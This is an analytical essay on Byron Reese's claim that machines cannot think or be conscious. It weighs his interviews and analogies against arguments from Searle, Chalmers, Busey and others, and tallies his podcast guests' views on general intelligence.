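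Reese said that nobody understands how brains work, yet they give rise to minds with properties that their parts lack. He is creative, for example, but none of his cells are. He is also conscious, so he can feel warm, which a thermometer can't. He said he has to think that these properties are part of intelligence, and he isn't convinced that we can make them "in a fab" (a computer chip factory).

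### Are people machines?

"Machine" can mean a device that someone built or anything that works entirely by physical causes. The evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, used the broader sense when he called himself "a machine that thinks." He said we know that machines can think like humans because such machines have been around for millennia. If he is right that brains work by physical causes alone, then some physical things can think, but it doesn't follow that engineers can build one.

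So the first half of Reese's claim is too strong. A star also works by physical causes, and nobody can build one. The second half, that a mechanical person would double in capability every two years, is a separate prediction about the pace of engineering and needs its own evidence.

The second half has a different problem, because a machine might do what people do even if it is a different kind of thing. A tractor, for example, can pull a horse's plough without being a horse. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* allows for this possibility, arguing that a system could have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at tasks that seem obvious to us.

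Reese could reply that doing what a person does includes feeling things. That would save the claim, but the claim would then imply little about what machines can accomplish, since a machine doesn't have to feel warm to do someone's accounts. Reese draws larger conclusions from it. He told Redefining AI that whether automation will take all the jobs also depends on whether people are machines, because if we aren't, machines won't be better than us at our jobs.

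Someone can also believe that people are machines and still think that today's machines lack something important. In his December 2018 essay, Reese described the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks that biologists are missing something big about living systems. Brooks calls it "the juice." A robot shut in a box works methodically through a series of steps to get out, while an animal desperately wants to be free. But Brooks is convinced that the juice is purely mechanical. If he is right, engineers might one day find out what it is and build it.

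### Could a mind emerge from circuits?

Etzioni's reply about understanding also applies to creativity, since a computer could be creative even if none of its transistors were. If a mind can have properties that its cells lack, we need a further reason to think a machine can't have properties that its circuits lack.

Reese's own examples make his doubt about machines harder to defend. In This Anthro Life's *Investigating Superorganisms and The Collective Intelligence of Humans* (2024), he compared a person to a clock, a machine that can tell the time although none of its gears can. He also likes to point out that bees are cold-blooded, while a beehive keeps itself at 97 degrees Fahrenheit. In his book *We Are Agora*, he argues that people together form a superorganism, a larger creature made up of smaller ones, and he told This Anthro Life that he believes this creature thinks. If he believes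 that a city full of people can form a thinking creature, he should be slow to rule out thought in a computer.

He might answer that hives and cities are made of living things and computers aren't. That is a real difference, but the clock shows that new properties can come from lifeless parts, so he would have to explain why minds are an exception.

In December 2023 Reese told the podcaster Ross Dawson that we cannot reproduce something emergent in us in a chip factory, though he didn't know whether it was "strong or weak emergence" (*Byron Reese on the human superorganism, collective intelligence, saving humanity* (2023)). As with Etzioni's claim about understanding, only strong emergence would help his argument, and even then he would need to show that circuits can't produce a mind as cells do. He told Dawson that his view was an intuition and that he could be wrong.

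### The hammer and the nail

Reese had argued about this in January 2020 with Andrew Busey, an entrepreneur who created early web chat systems, in episode 105 of Voices in AI. Busey thought we are probably living in a simulation, since people may one day be able to build simulations as complex as themselves. Reese said Busey was assuming that consciousness can be programmed. He asked why our experience of the world isn't proof that we are not in a simulation, since a video game character doesn't experience the game.

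It would be proof only if nothing in a simulation could have experiences. Busey disputed this, replying that people had been working with computers for less than a century and that it was too early to say what computers could do.

Reese then asked whether an iPhone and a person are the same type of thing, differing only in scale. Busey said he might agree "in a very simplified level." He thought brains were effectively a type of computer, though much more complex, and allowed that neurons might do something nobody yet understands, such as quantum computation.

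Reese found it implausible that inanimate matter could have a first-person experience. "My hammer doesn't experience the nail," he said. He asked whether Busey was dodging the question by saying that we will understand consciousness once we understand the brain.

Busey answered that a computer is not inanimate in the way a hammer is. Signals pass through it, and time is a core part of how it works, as it is for the mind. He thought time was probably critical to consciousness, because nobody can plan without some idea of the future or learn without some idea of the past. He added that his phone might alert him that Duke, his old university, was about to play basketball, and that the phone would seem to a kindergartner to be aware of things around it.

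"Fair enough," said Reese, and he asked when Busey had graduated from Duke.

Busey was right that the hammer is a poor comparison, because a running computer stores information about past events and uses it to determine what to do next, while nothing happens inside a hammer that could be an experience of a nail. But that is still far from consciousness. Busey first said that a computer understands time, then corrected himself to say that it uses time, and he agreed that the basketball alert was just programming.

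Reese's appeal to inanimate matter also applies to people. The atoms in a neuron are no more alive than the atoms in a hammer, so if it were implausible that such matter could experience anything, it would be implausible that people do. He is right that nobody can explain how a brain produces experience, but that ignorance makes it harder to say what else could or could not produce it.

### Does intelligence need experience?

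Even if Reese is right that no computer will ever feel anything, he would still have to show that intelligence requires feelings. As we have seen, Bengio said that some kinds of intelligence don't require them.

One could defend a connection between intelligence and experience by arguing that experience helps produce intelligent behavior. An animal that is afraid or in pain has a reason to care how things turn out, and caring may drive it to keep looking for a way out of the box. But a program can also keep searching until it reaches a goal, so the defender would have to name something that only a feeling creature can do.

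The evidence from people is mixed. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can often guess an object's location there far more accurately than chance. So some of what sight does can happen without the experience of seeing. But these patients use the information much less than sighted people do, and often only when someone asks them to guess. That fits the idea that experience helps, though the brain damage may explain it equally well.

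Reese also objects to words that credit machines with experience. In the December 2018 essay, he gave the example of saying that a computer "sees" someone repeatedly type the wrong password and "understands" that it may be an attack. Two months later, the World Economic Forum published his essay *Our language needs to evolve alongside AI. Here's how* (Reese, 2019). He doesn't always avoid such words himself. The title of his 2022 book, *Stories, Dice, and Rocks That Think*, describes computer chips as rocks that think, which he told Redefining AI was a metaphor. A computer connected to a camera sees if "seeing" means picking up information from light and using it, but it may well not see if the word means having a visual experience. Better vocabulary would make it clearer which of these someone is claiming, but it can't settle which of them intelligence requires.

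Some people now reject Reese's other premise, that machines feel nothing. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI is already conscious. His opinion doesn't establish that it is, since there is no agreed test for consciousness. But it shows that examples like the thermometer and the hammer are too easy. Almost everyone agrees that those feel nothing, which tells us little about a system that can discuss its own feelings.

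### Searle on simulated rain

The philosopher John Searle gave a more careful argument in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs." He wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, so there is no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything. This is close to what Reese told Brooker about the hurricane. Searle's Chinese Room, which Reese described to Etzioni, is meant to support the same conclusion.

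Searle only partly supports Reese's view. Reese claims that people are not machines, but Searle held that a machine can obviously think, since we are machines and we think. He denied that running a program could be enough for thought. In his view, a thinking machine would also need the brain's power to cause understanding, and he left open whether people could build something with that power out of other materials.

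Functionalists, who define the mind by what it does, often reply that the whole system, including the books, understands Chinese even though the man in the room doesn't. In his December 2018 essay, Reese answered for Searle's side that the man could memorise all the books and still have no idea what he was writing. But functionalists can say that the system would then be inside the man's head and still be separate from him. On their view, he runs the program as a computer does, so the system can understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

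A stronger reply does not involve the room. In the same essay, Reese's case for AGI included a mechanical neuron that works exactly like a living one. In a gradual version that the philosopher David Chalmers developed in 1995, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. The person's behaviour never changes, because each chip does what the old neuron did. If experience depends on living cells, it must fade or disappear along the way, while the person keeps sincerely saying that everything feels normal. Chalmers found it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. Searle had already described such a loss of experience as one possible outcome.

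If Chalmers is right that a mind depends on how its parts work together, a chip factory could in principle make one. But his argument assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does, and it applies only to a machine organised like a brain, which a language model isn't. So it is a good reply to Reese's claim that no machine could ever have what people have, but it gives little reason to think that any particular chatbot has it.

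### How many guests disagreed with him?

Reese told Redefining AI that he always asked his podcast guests whether general intelligence is possible, and that 97 out of 100 said yes. A few minutes later, he said that 97 percent of his "AI people" believe they are machines, compared with about 20 percent of the general public.

Reese treats these two questions as one because he thinks the answer to either settles the other, but his guests' replies show that it doesn't always. One of the three who said no told him that a neuron may be more complicated than a supercomputer. That is a reason to think that people would be very hard to build, but they could still be machines. Another said that machines don't have souls, which is much closer to denying that people are machines.

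The numbers are also informal. In December 2023 Reese told Dawson that he had asked all 118 guests and that all but three, or about 97 percent, had said yes, so the earlier figure may have been rounded. But Wolfram appeared on the podcast twice, so 118 episodes would have had at most 117 different guests. The figure for the public comes from Reese asking audiences at his talks, who are not a random sample. Some people who think the brain is entirely physical may also dislike being called machines.

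The wording of the question also matters. In August 2018 Reese told Wiltz that he asked everyone whether AGI was possible "given all the techniques we now have," and that most people said no. That is consistent with the later tally, since someone can think that AGI is possible but will take new methods. But it means the 97 percent were not saying that the AI techniques of their day could produce AGI.

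Reese has a fair reason for mentioning the gap. He said that when AI researchers predict that machines will overtake people, they start from an assumption most of the public doesn't share, and that the predictions are more frightening to someone who doesn't know this. But the gap isn't evidence for either group's view.

### Has ChatGPT changed his mind?

Reese was doubtful before ChatGPT came out. In July 2022, Danaylov called him a "techno-optimist but AI-skeptic" in *Byron Reese on Stories, Dice and Rocks That Think*.

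In an essay on the history of information published a year after ChatGPT's release, Reese and Hurt (2023) placed language models last in a sequence that began with DNA and continued through brains, speech, writing, printing and the internet. For billions of years, DNA was the only place to store information, and adding to it took millennia, whereas a brain can learn something in seconds. They described language models as an attempt to gather all human knowledge in a single source, so that someone who asks how a cold differs from the flu gets one good answer instead of millions of web pages. They called this a promise and "not yet the reality."

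The essay is enthusiastic, but it discusses what language models store, not whether they think. Two weeks later, Reese told Dawson that he loved AI but still did not believe general intelligence was possible. He thought it was huge that ChatGPT was consolidating human knowledge, but warned against asking it to drive your car or tell you whom to marry.

In March 2024, Reese said on This Anthro Life that future technology would guide people the way a metal detector guides someone on a beach, who can dig anywhere but will probably dig where it beeps. People would still be the "moral agents" who make the choices.

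Language models seem to have changed Reese's view of what AI is good for, but not of what it is. They fit his older story about outsourcing, in which paper holds a telephone number without remembering it. That comparison was easier to accept when chatbots mainly answered questions than it is now that agents can complete some freelance projects from start to finish, because a store of knowledge does no work until someone uses it. Reese could say that such an agent still feels nothing, but each new job it can do makes it harder to maintain that no machine can ever do what a person does.

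He has discussed AI in other interviews since then, but their published descriptions list the topics and not his answers. In February 2024, VUX World's *Esteemed author, Byron Reese, discusses the impact of AI* covered why a person's view of what computers can do depends on whether they think reality is "monistic or dualistic," meaning made of one basic kind of thing or two, such as matter and mind. In March, Skeptic's *Does Humanity Function as a Single Superorganism?* discussed whether AI could become conscious. According to the title of a June episode, Unpacking the Digital Shelf's *Worried about AI?*, Reese was 93 percent sure that people didn't have to be worried, but he could be that sure whether or not he thinks AI is intelligent.

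In his conversation with Dawson on 13 December 2023, Reese made his latest clear public statement that general intelligence is impossible. Most of the progress in AI agents came after that. The latest interview listed in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of byron reese* is from 5 January 2025, but its description is about superorganisms, not AI.
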